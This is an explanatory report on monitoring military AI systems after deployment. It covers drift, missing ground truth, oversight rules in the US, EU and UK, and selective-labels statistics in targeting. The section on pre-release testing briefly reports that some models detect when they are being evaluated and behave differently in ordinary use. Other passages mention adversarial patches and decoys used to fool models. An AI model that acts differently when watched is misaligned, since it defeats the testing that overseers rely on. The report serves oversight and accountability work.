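# Monitoring military AI after deployment: what can and cannot be observed

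## What is post-deployment monitoring, and which AI do armed forces use?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to analyse images, propose targets, steer drones, plan supplies and answer staff questions. Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of such a system after it has entered at least partial operational use. It is meant to show whether the system still does what its builders and testers expected once real operators use it on real data.

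The definition comes from *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The definition is broad. A trial with a single brigade counts as deployment, and both a yearly re-test and a continuous data feed count as monitoring. It excludes wider questions, such as how fast an economy adopts AI. The survey draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with more than 250 participants, including staff of the US Department of Defense (the Department), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. One participant asked how to monitor a system in an air-gapped environment, meaning a network with no connection to the public internet, but the survey records no answer.

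### Six categories of monitoring

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. They had civilian systems mainly in mind, but each category has a military counterpart.

Functionality monitoring checks whether a system still works as intended, for example whether a model that recognises tanks in drone video still finds them when the season changes or the enemy brings a new type. Operational monitoring checks the infrastructure the system runs on, such as whether the servers behind a staff chatbot respond in time. This is a practical worry, since Cameron Stanley, the head of the Department's AI office, told a conference in September 2026 that it lacked computing capacity (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

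Human factors monitoring examines how people and the system work together. A command might measure whether its officers understand why the software ranks one target above another, and whether they still examine the hundredth proposal as closely as the first. Security monitoring checks for attacks and misuse. General Randall Reed, who commands US military transport, has warned that adversaries may manipulate algorithms and push logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence", as Lawrence (2026) reports in *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*.

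Compliance monitoring checks a system against laws, standards and directives, such as the Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. The last category, large-scale impacts, covers wide downstream effects. In military use, these include harm to civilians over a whole campaign, which may show a pattern that is not visible in any single strike report.

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. If an enemy paints decoys that fool an image model, the loss of accuracy falls under functionality and the deception under security. Operational and compliance monitoring received less attention than the other categories in both the workshops and the literature.

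### Why testing before release is not enough

Unlike people who monitor a system in use, testers choose its inputs and usually know the right answers, but they cannot foresee every input it will receive in war. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the Department's AI office together with two research organisations, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, explains that a full test can require more data than anyone can feasibly collect, so uncommon situations go untested. Engineers cannot easily fill this gap by reasoning about the system, because a small change to the input of a deep neural network may alter the output drastically, and there is typically no formal theory that guarantees the network's behaviour.

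Rao and colleagues add two difficulties that matter most for generative models, which write text or produce images. The same input can produce different outputs, so one good answer in a test doesn't guarantee good answers later. Researchers have also found models that detect when they are being evaluated, so these models may behave differently in ordinary use.

After release, engineers retrain models, sensors degrade, and the conditions in which a system operates change. Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in what those data signify, that can lower its accuracy. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) distinguish several forms of drift in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies. In data drift, the inputs move away from the training data, as when snow covers terrain that a model learned in summer. In concept drift, the relation between input and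 correct answer changes. For example, if an enemy starts to move ammunition in civilian lorries, the lorries look the same as before but their military meaning has changed. If *x* stands for the input and *y* for the correct answer, data drift is a change in the probability distribution P(*x*), and concept drift is a change in P(*y* | *x*).

Even thorough tests can miss a fault that falls outside each team's speciality. Kapusta and colleagues imagine a robot that passes every review. A cybersecurity team checks its software for known weaknesses, and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither checks whether a specially designed patch in the camera's view could make the robot move dangerously.

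Kapusta and colleagues therefore treat approval as conditional. Confidence in a fielded system holds only while the system stays within its defined scope, remains effective and carries acceptable risks. They want programmes to track the algorithm's performance, its operating conditions, the system's health, and signs of drift or mishaps, and to gather operators' feedback and failure reports separately. They also want programmes to reassess systems at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever somebody identifies a possible unforeseen risk. However, the framework sets no pass marks and assigns no roles, so two programmes could both follow it and do very different amounts of monitoring.

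### From input to known effect

To judge a military AI system in use, an observer has to follow a chain of events. The model receives an input and produces an output. A person decides what to do about the output, and someone acts on that decision. The action has an effect, and someone may later learn what it was.

In a simple case, an AI system takes a frame of drone video and draws a box labelled "tank" on a screen. An officer approves the target and a gun crew fires. The shell may hit a tank, a tractor or an empty field. A second drone may pass over the next morning and show what the shell hit.

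Air forces have turned much of this sequence into formal procedure. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the cycle US commands use to plan air strikes. It takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the day on which aircraft fly. Planners develop and rank targets, match them with weapons and aircraft, and write the order. Crews fly the missions, and analysts assess what the strikes achieved, which informs the next list of targets. This assessment includes battle damage assessment, the military's estimate of what a strike hit and with what effect. If an AI system is scored using that estimate, any errors in the estimate carry over into the score.

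A measurement at one point in the chain cannot replace a measurement at a later point. For example, a server log may record every input and output but not whether the officer looked at the image, and a record of the officer's approval is not evidence that the object was a tank.

The chain can break for three reasons. Sometimes nobody can measure the outcome, for instance because the target lies under rubble in enemy territory. Sometimes a device recorded the data but never sent them, because it had no link or the explosion destroyed it. And sometimes an organisation has the information, but classification rules or a contract keep it from the people who want to check. Each problem needs a different remedy. A better sensor, for example, does not give anyone access to a classified file.

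### Scoring an output

Every accuracy figure depends on ground truth, the actual facts used to judge whether an AI output is right or wrong. Two common measures are precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged objects that the system identified correctly. Recall is the share of the real objects of interest that the system flagged.

Suppose a valley contains 100 tanks, and a model flags 80 objects, 60 of which are tanks. Its precision is 60/80, or 75 percent, and its recall is 60/100, or 60 percent. An analyst can work out the precision by re-examining the 80 flagged objects. To work out the recall, the analyst must also know how many tanks the model missed, which can't be determined from the flagged objects.

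After deployment, ground truth is often late, expensive or unavailable. Naveed and colleagues report that engineers then rely on proxies, chiefly drift in the inputs and shifts in the mix of predictions. If a model that used to label 5 percent of vehicles as military begins to label 20 percent that way, the model may have changed, or an armoured column may have arrived. Concept drift is even harder to detect with these proxies, because accuracy can fall while both stay level. A change in a proxy is therefore a reason to investigate, but a lack of change is only weak evidence that the model is working well.

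Proxies and accuracy scores both require telemetry, the data that a system records about its inputs, outputs and condition and sends to the people monitoring it. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops thought that organisations make too little use of the telemetry they have. They also described the difficulty of assembling logs when a system's parts run on many separate machines, as they normally do in a large military network.

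### Four kinds of military AI

What telemetry exists, and where it can travel, depends on what a system does and where it runs.

Decision-support systems run mainly at headquarters and propose or rank options, such as targets, for a person to decide on. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define them by six functions: they take in data of many kinds, generate information for individual users, let those users build their own displays, automate steps that carry out a decision, share a common body of knowledge, and exchange data directly with older systems. Their examples include Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, Chinese experiments, and the American Maven Smart System. Maven's users grew from about 50,000 to more than 100,000 during 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Because these systems merge many sources, an error on a commander's screen may come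 from a sensor, an intelligence report or a model, and a monitor needs records of all of them to trace the error.

Chatbots and agents run on staff networks. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, often using other software. The Department opened its own platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025, and by September 2026 it offered Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Harper gives an official count of 1.7 million people who had used it, out of a workforce of 3 million, including about half a million who used it nearly every day. Personnel had also created 100,000 agents. Graham (2026) reported a higher number of users the same week, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used a service, so the two official figures must be based on different dates or definitions.

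GenAI.mil runs on a network for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Officials plan to bring the same class of models to the Department's secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, which admit only people on a named list. Information is classified as secret if its disclosure could cause serious damage to national security, and as top secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. The Department also labels computing environments by Impact Level, with Level 6 for secret data and Level 7 for more restricted data. Classification governs who may see information and is separate from an air gap, which is the physical isolation of a network. A system behind an air gap may still send plenty of telemetry to monitors on the same side.

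Perception models run aboard drones and vehicles, where they interpret data from cameras and other sensors. Turing Post's *Topic 39*, a newsletter article, reports that in Ukraine operators approve the target and AI then flies the final attack run. In trials, this raised the probability of a hit from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Those figures measure whether the drone reached the target its operator chose, not whether the operator chose correctly. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the US military is testing automated recognition of targets such as tanks. Perception models often have to work in disconnected operation, with a weak, intermittent or absent link to the people who maintain them.

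Logistics and administrative tools are in some respects the easiest military AI to check. The US Army is piloting one that lets soldiers look up repair references and parts, and record faults for a supervisor to vet (Lawrence 2026, *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs*). If the tool's advice is wrong, the vehicle may well fail to start, and the mechanic learns of the error within hours. The input data can be a weak point. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the reports Army ammunition planning relies on have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and an AI planner could turn wrong stock figures into a plausible delivery plan.

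Some products expand from one kind of use into others. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that Maven, which became known for targeting, now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. A monitoring plan written for a product's original use may therefore miss much of what people later do with it.

### Who might watch

Rao and colleagues include who should do the monitoring in their list of unsettled questions. In a military setting there are six candidates, each at a different point along the chain.

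The operating unit is the troops or staff who use a system day to day. They see its outputs first and may know the scene well enough to spot a mistake, but they also have other work to do. Workshop participants warned that users tend to ignore automated requests for feedback, or answer only when they are unhappy.

The owner is the programme office or command responsible for the fielded system. It can require telemetry, order retraining or withdraw the system. The vendor is the company that built the model or the product around it. It knows the technology best, but how much it can see of military use varies.

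An evaluator judges a system independently of both. The Pentagon's office for this is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose main task is to establish whether new weapons work before they reach the troops. The office may not keep up as the Pentagon tries to field weapons faster, according to a June 2026 audit described in Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

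The audit came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress. Such auditors examine how an agency manages its systems more often than they measure a model themselves. GAO notes that the Department's AI strategy of November 2023 adopted the four principles of GAO's accountability framework, one of which is monitoring. Adopting principles does not ensure that an agency follows them, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the federal agencies it spoke with did not regularly collect and share lessons from buying AI. Legislators depend heavily on such audits and on the Department's own reports. In *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (2026), Hale describes officials boasting of using AI to write some of those reports.

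The outside public, including journalists and researchers, has the least access and relies on what the others release, which can shrink quickly. After a presidential order of September 2026 told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the Department renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office and redesigned its website. The leadership page now lists two officials, and spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven programme (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

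## How does military monitoring differ from civilian monitoring?

Civilian rules usually divide monitoring among several parties with different interests. One example is the rules for software that ranks emergency calls for an ambulance service. Like targeting software, it ranks people under time pressure, and a human acts on the ranking. The European Union's 2024 AI Act classes such software as high-risk. The Act's duties for high-risk systems set out in detail who has to monitor what, but they do not apply yet, so nobody knows how well they will work.

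### An ambulance service under the EU AI Act

The vendor, which the Act calls the provider, has the main duty. Article 72 requires it to write a monitoring plan and to collect, document and analyse data on the software's performance for as long as the software is in use, with effort in proportion to the risk. Much of the data will come from the ambulance service, which the Act calls the deployer. Article 26 requires the service to monitor the software in operation, keep the automatic logs for at least six months and, if it has reason to think the software is dangerous, suspend use and alert both the vendor and the authorities.

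Article 73 requires the vendor to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, a public regulator, in the country where it happened. Serious incidents include a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights. The vendor must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days if someone died and 2 days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. It must then investigate, and it may not alter the software in a way that could hide the cause before informing the authority.

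Imagine that a man calls an ambulance with tightness in his chest and the software gives him a low priority. The crew arrives after 40 minutes and finds he has had a heart attack, and he dies in hospital. Within a day, the crew's notes and the hospital's diagnosis record what was wrong with him, and the ambulance service can compare them with its logs. The vendor must report the death if there is a reasonable likelihood that the software contributed to it. If both keep quiet, his widow can complain to the authority under Article 85, as can anyone with grounds to believe someone has broken the Act. Article 86 lets people affected by certain AI-based decisions ask for an explanation of the system's part in them.

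Even civilian monitoring has gaps. A patient who waited too long but recovered may never appear in any statistic, and the vendor has an interest in finding that its product was not to blame. Even within the Act's civilian scope, Article 72 does not require police forces to give vendors sensitive operational data. Still, the vendor, ambulance service, hospital, family and regulator each hold part of the evidence, so none of them can easily suppress all of it.

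### What changes in war

If the same kind of software ranks targets, the family is the first source of information to be lost. The people a strike harms may be dead, displaced or on the far side of a front line, and they may not know that software played any part. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) recalls a friendly-fire incident in Afghanistan that shows how much this matters. In August 2009, Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in a long mountain firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and both the snipers and the machine-gun team reported movement. Ramos authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos learned of the mistake almost at once from a panicked radio call, because the victims were on the same side and had radios, whereas a family in a nearby village would have had no such way to report it.

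The case involved no AI, but it also shows that several sources can agree and still be wrong. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, and he objects only to letting it decide whether to kill. For someone monitoring a model, its agreement with the other sources on a screen is weak evidence of accuracy, especially if those sources share the same mistaken assumption.

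Military systems also face enemies who adapt to them. Some civilian systems have opponents too, such as fraudsters who probe a bank's filters, but in war this is normal. Ramos contrasts the open sky, where sensors can tell objects apart fairly easily, with a city street full of rubble, wrecked vehicles and civilians, where fighters deliberately blend in. A fall in the number of vehicles a model flags may therefore mean only that the enemy has learned to hide them.

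An opponent can deliberately cause an incident. US Senator Gallego (2026) warned the secretary of defense that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems into harming allied troops or civilians in order to get a host country to restrict American access to its bases. Investigators therefore have to establish whether a system failed on its own or someone induced the failure, because the two kinds of failure require different repairs.

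Military use is also irregular, which weakens the statistics. If each use has a probability *p* of error and the uses are independent, the chance of *n* uses without error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives a 95 percent upper confidence limit on the error rate, which is roughly 3/*n*. A busy ambulance service may handle 3,000 calls in a few days, and if all of them went well, the error rate is probably below 0.1 percent. A weapon that units have used 20 times without a mistake could still have an error rate of about 14 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because uses in war are not independent, and errors cluster once the enemy finds a decoy that works.

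Use of a military AI system may surge when a war begins. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe the opening of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Such a period yields far more data than years of exercises, but the people who could check the data have the least time to do so.

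Secrecy and weak communications also limit how military units can share the evidence they have. An ambulance service can send its logs to the vendor over the internet, but a military unit may not have permission to send its logs or a connection to send them over.

Finally, the military customer is often also the regulator, whereas a civilian user such as an ambulance service cannot exempt itself from the AI Act. The US Department of Defense writes the rules for autonomous weapons, buys the weapons, tests them, uses them and decides on exceptions. Some of these roles are separated within the department. For example, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is independent of the programme offices. Congress can also demand reports.

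### Where civilian rules stop

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. The word "exclusively" matters when a product has both civilian and military customers. If a company sells the same image model to a coastguard for sea rescue and to a navy for targeting, the rescue version can fall under the Act even though the navy's does not. The vendor might then have a legal duty to monitor how the model performs in sea rescue but not in targeting.

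American civilian agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before use and then keep monitoring it, with periodic human review. The monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system, its data or its context of use. Agencies must also train operators, gather feedback from users and the public, and give affected people a way to appeal where appropriate. An agency must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply, unless its own chief AI officer grants a waiver. American civilian agencies therefore also regulate themselves to a considerable degree, though appeals give outsiders a way to report errors.

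M-25-21 does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system. Under federal law, that category includes systems for intelligence, weapons and the command of military forces, but generally not systems for routine administration such as payroll, finance and logistics. The civilian rules may therefore apply to some of the Department's AI, such as a tool that helps clerks process pay claims, but they do not apply to the Maven Smart System.

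The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered officials to write a policy for the excluded systems within 90 days, with reporting requirements. The policy should be as consistent with the civilian rules as possible, "to the extent appropriate". The memorandum also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024, and its associated guidance. That guidance had included ongoing monitoring among its minimum practices for high-impact national security AI.

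### What the Pentagon's test manual requires

The Department of Defense has its own monitoring rules in *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024. The manual governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems and extends that testing to the period after deployment. It applies to secret special access programmes as well as ordinary ones.

Four of its requirements concern monitoring directly. Each programme's test strategy must include a system monitoring plan to spot changes in the design or the environment that may call for more testing. The programme manager must set the criteria that trigger new tests and reports once the system is in the field. Test organisations must make it possible to detect data drift in time. They must also support ways to control a fielded system that performs badly, such as sending automatic alerts, disengaging it, or returning it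 to an earlier version or a safer mode.

For a model that finds vehicles in drone video, these rules could work as follows. The monitoring plan lists snow, a new camera and a new type of enemy vehicle as changes to watch for. Analysts re-examine 200 flagged objects each week, and the programme requires a new test if precision falls below 70 percent. When the first snow falls, software detects that the images no longer resemble the training data and alerts the operators. Precision drops to 60 percent, so the unit goes back to an older model that copes better with snow, and testers begin retesting the newer one. The figures in this example are invented because the manual leaves such numbers to each programme. It sets no minimum accuracy or interval between checks, and it doesn't define "timely".

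The manual also refers to data drift and "model drift" without defining either, and does not mention concept drift. A programme could comply by checking only whether new images still resemble earlier ones. That check would not reveal that civilian lorries had begun to carry ammunition, because the lorries would look the same.

Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, and this set should grow over time. They also work with the programme manager to secure contractual access to the developer's training data, model parameters and training methods. This access lets an evaluator investigate why a fielded model's performance has declined, which an outside customer of a commercial AI service can rarely do.

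The manual's largest gap is its scope. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) until test procedures for them mature, though it still tells testers to account for "hallucinations", a term mostly used for generative models. If a platform combines an image model with a language model, as Maven did in the Iran campaign, the manual covers the part that finds vehicles in a picture but apparently not the part that writes the summary or ranks the list.

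The manual also does not create anything like the AI Act's incident reports. Test organisations must document unexpected outcomes, but the results stay within the Department. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can approve exceptions for programmes on its oversight list, and the manual does not require anyone to publish those exceptions.

### The strategy and the memorandum of 2026

The Department's AI strategy of January 2026 made further exceptions easier. Kane and Chaudhry report that it created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that do not come from a statute. The manual is an internal rule, so the board can presumably waive much of it, though not the testing laws behind it. The manual's own exceptions need not be made public, so outsiders cannot assume that a programme with no published exceptions has followed it in full.

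The strategy also called for the Department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo on the strategy argued that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. There is a case for speed, since a force that waits two years for a perfect test may fight with tools its enemy has already surpassed. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy, agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but object that the Department has not expanded its capacity to evaluate models at the same pace. They argue that when nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and work around it.

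Frequent replacement also complicates monitoring, even when each model is good. If a new model arrives every few months, monitors must establish a new baseline for drift each time, and a unit may have barely enough cases to judge one version before the next replaces it.

NSPM-11 gives monitoring a more prominent place than the strategy does, at least in its definitions. It requires national security AI to be controllable, and defines "controllability" as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action. A log of outputs alone would not satisfy this definition, because it requires the ability to monitor outcomes. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which covers the detection and analysis of failures, but the term appears nowhere else in the public text. It may appear in the classified annex that the memorandum orders.

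Kane and Chaudhry criticize NSPM-11 for naming no office to carry out assurance and directing no money to it. The memorandum does order the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit standard testing methods within 120 days, including methods for sustaining high-security systems. Even with those methods in place, it would remain unclear who has the time and staff to do the testing.

### Autonomous weapons and Congress

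A separate Department of Defense rule, Directive 3000.09, governs autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. According to Gallego's letter, its safeguards require that weapons work as intended, stay within geographical limits, allow operators to terminate an engagement, and withstand manipulation by an adversary. Senior officials normally review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for an urgent military need.

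The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive's categories depend mainly on the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. Software that only recommends targets does not fit these categories well. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. Members of the House of Representatives have also proposed requiring the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

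NSPM-11 ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September 2026) and a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. In the last week of that period, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* was still urging the Pentagon to use the update to preserve human control. Annual reviews could quickly bring lessons from the field into the rules, but they could also loosen the rules a little each year, which is close to what Gallego feared from a hasty revision.

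Congress has imposed three reporting duties on the Department in successive defence laws, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The Department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, report annually until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and notify the committees of any waiver within 30 days. The waiver notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. However, it goes to the committees, so the public may learn of it later or not at all.

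Another provision requires a standard framework for assessing the Department's AI models by June 2027, and assessments of its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the Department use it in a year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer users than that. The timetable is also slow for models that the Department wants to adopt within a month of release.

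A June 2026 draft from the Senate Armed Services Committee would go further, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would require the Department to give operators adequate monitoring data and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, such as a weapon locking on to a school bus but not firing. In that respect the draft is broader than Article 73 of the AI Act, which applies only after serious harm.

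### Legal review that continues during use

Britain's main rule for defence AI is Joint Service Publication 936, issued in November 2024. It applies to systems throughout their life and makes named senior officers responsible for them. Its standard for human control is "appropriate human oversight", according to a comparison of allied policies in The Cove, a professional journal of the Australian Army. NATO's principles use the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Such phrases assign responsibility to people but do not specify how often they should measure a system's accuracy or what they should do when it falls.

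International law also emphasizes the time before use. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states, when they develop or adopt a new weapon, to check whether it would be lawful. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper from the Asser Institute, Kwik (2025) proposes that such reviews continue during use and that commanders take account of what earlier deployments revealed.

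Kwik builds the argument on two imagined accidents. In one, autonomous drones kill civilians because a pattern on traditional clothing, seen from a particular angle, confuses the model. Testers had included local dress but had not tried that angle. Several platoons have similar incidents during a one-month operation, and each might think its own was a freak accident. A central office that received all the reports could see what they had in common and warn every unit.

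In the other case, officers under pressure phrase their questions to a targeting chatbot urgently. The urgent phrasing leads the model to favour speed over accuracy, and it misidentifies targets. After a month, an outside organisation reports that many of the approved targets were civilian. Nobody acted recklessly in either case, and Kwik accepts that the first deaths may have been unavoidable. The failure would be letting the same thing happen again once the cause could have been found.

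Kwik does not present this as binding law, and notes that armed forces already have many of these practices in their doctrine but apply them inconsistently. Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software counts as a weapon that needs a review. The harder practical problem is that somebody must notice an error before iteration can correct it. In the chatbot case, the military learned of the error from outsiders. Without them, reviews could have kept approving the system because no errors had been recorded.

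### Where armed forces have the advantage

An army is in several respects better placed to monitor AI than an ambulance service, partly because it can order its people to report errors. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues said that ordinary users ignore requests for feedback, but a commander can make reporting an AI error as routine as reporting a damaged vehicle, and can discipline those who don't do it. Ramos told the commander at once that the mistaken order to fire was the platoon leader's own responsibility. Many forces also hold after-action reviews, in which a unit compares its plan with what happened and discusses why. These reviews could easily include a question about the AI's performance. However, soldiers may hesitate to report an error honestly if it could end a career, and the report usually goes to the same chain of command that approved the action.

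Armed forces can also control the whole system. A civilian vendor may have hundreds of customers with different computers, settings and levels of training, and cannot force any of them to install a correction. A military can prescribe the hardware and training, keep half its units on the old version for comparison, and order every unit to stop using a faulty model. NSPM-11 also calls for contracts that bar companies from materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Where companies comply with such clauses, the military knows which version was running on a given day and can distinguish a change in the model from a change in the enemy.

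## Which errors can the owner of a system count?

The owner of a military AI system can count only the errors that someone looked for, and people mostly check the things that the system flagged and they then acted on. If a detector marks a vehicle as a tank and a gun crew fires at it, a drone may return to see what the shell hit, but if the detector overlooks a tank, nobody has a reason to send a drone to that spot.

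Proposals that an officer rejects also tend to go unchecked. The officer may have rejected a target because it looked like a tractor, or may have rejected a real tank because it was beside a hospital, out of range or less important than other targets. The owner will therefore underrate the system by counting every rejection as a false alarm, or overrate it by ignoring rejections when officers act mainly on the clearest cases.

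### Selective labels and verification bias

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A label is the correct answer for a case, and labels are selective when someone's decision determines which cases get one. In the standard example, bail in the United States, a court can learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases them, so the records cannot show what the detained defendants would have done. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) cites Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) as studies of the problem in bail data.

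Those studies relied on cases reaching judges more or less at random and on some judges being more lenient. Lenient judges release the kind of defendant whom a strict judge would detain, so the studies could observe outcomes for such defendants. An armed force could compare its duty officers in the same way if their shifts rotate. However, nobody should fire on a doubtful target to obtain a label, so the method suits cases where acting on a flag means sending a second sensor.

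Medical researchers call the same problem verification bias. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only if a blood test result exceeds a threshold, so they know little about cancers in men who score below it. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, checking only the positive results makes a test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) look too high, because most of the cases the test missed are left out of the calculation. Even researchers with good records often make this mistake. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54 percent of 112 studies in major medical journals.

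Statistical corrections for selective labels often fail, and can do so even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018). Many corrections give extra weight to the kinds of case that people rarely checked, which only works if they checked some of them. If officers never pursue vehicles under camouflage nets, there are no verdicts on those vehicles to weight. The paper suggests instead that analysts treat a kind of case as negative if experts consistently reject it. This is risky in war, because officers trained in the same way may all reject the same real targets.

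Selective labels can also mislead developers who retrain a model on its own results. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which, after deployment, the only visible cases are those where the model's "yes" was correct, so the data contain no sign of an error. Similarly, an image model retrained only on confirmed strikes would learn more about the tanks it already finds and nothing about those it overlooks.

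### A worked example

Suppose a detector scans 10,000 objects in a month of drone video and flags 600 of them as military vehicles. Operators act on 300 of the flags. Follow-up produces a verdict on 200, and 180 of those turn out to be military vehicles. (All the numbers are invented.)

Of the 200 flags with a verdict, 180 were correct, so the observed precision is 90 percent. The other 400 flags have no verdict. Operators did not act on 300 of them, and follow-up failed for the remaining 100, perhaps because of cloud cover or an inconclusive battle damage assessment.

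If all 400 were wrong, the detector's precision over its 600 flags would be 180/600, or 30 percent. If all 400 were right, it would be (180 + 400)/600, or 96.7 percent. The records are compatible with any value in between. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) states more generally that a model's average error cannot be determined from selective labels without further assumptions.

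Recall also depends on how many of the 9,400 unflagged objects are military vehicles, and nobody has checked them. If none are, recall is 100 percent. If all are, and only the 180 confirmed flags are correct, recall is 180/9,580, or 1.9 percent. That range is too wide to be useful, so in practice the owner cannot compute recall.

A faster system makes the problem worse unless the number of people who check it grows too. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on the journalist Katrina Manson, reported that large language models had raised the number of targets the Maven Smart System could process from about 1,000 to 5,000 a day. Manson said the ability to verify or cross-check was eroding. Suppose the detector in the example also produces five times as many flags, 3,000 instead of 600, while follow-up still yields 200 verdicts, 180 of them confirmations. Observed precision stays at 90 percent, but the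 true figure could now be anywhere from 6 to 99.3 percent.

The simplest way to get a single figure is to assume that the unchecked flags resemble the checked ones. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a widely used medical correction, the Begg and Greenes method, which scales up from verified to unverified patients in this way. Here it would mean that 90 percent of the 600 flags, or 540, were right. That is fair only if the choice of which flags to check had nothing to do with whether they were right. If officers acted on the sharpest images, the unchecked flags are probably right less often. If only 220 of the 400 unchecked flags were right, adding the 180 correct checked flags gives 400 out of 600, a true precision of 67 percent.

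### What a random check adds

To estimate how many military vehicles the detector missed, analysts have to examine a random sample of the objects it did not flag. Suppose they check 470 of the 9,400 unflagged objects, or one in 20, and find 5 real military vehicles. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of about 100 missed vehicles among all the unflagged objects. If 400 flags were right, there were about 500 real vehicles in total, and recall is 400/500, or about 80 percent.

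This estimate is much better than none, but it rests on only five vehicles. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 33 to 232 misses, which corresponds to recall between 63 and 92 percent. More elaborate statistics may not help much. The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found that these methods fall short when there are few false negatives, the medical term for misses.

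The analysts may also overlook vehicles. If they spot only five out of every six, the estimate rises from 5 to 6 in the sample and to 120 overall, and recall drops to 77 percent. Operators might send a second drone to look at a flagged object, but an analyst checking an unflagged one may only look at the same image again. A tank hidden well enough to fool the model may also fool the analyst, in which case the check will undercount the misses.

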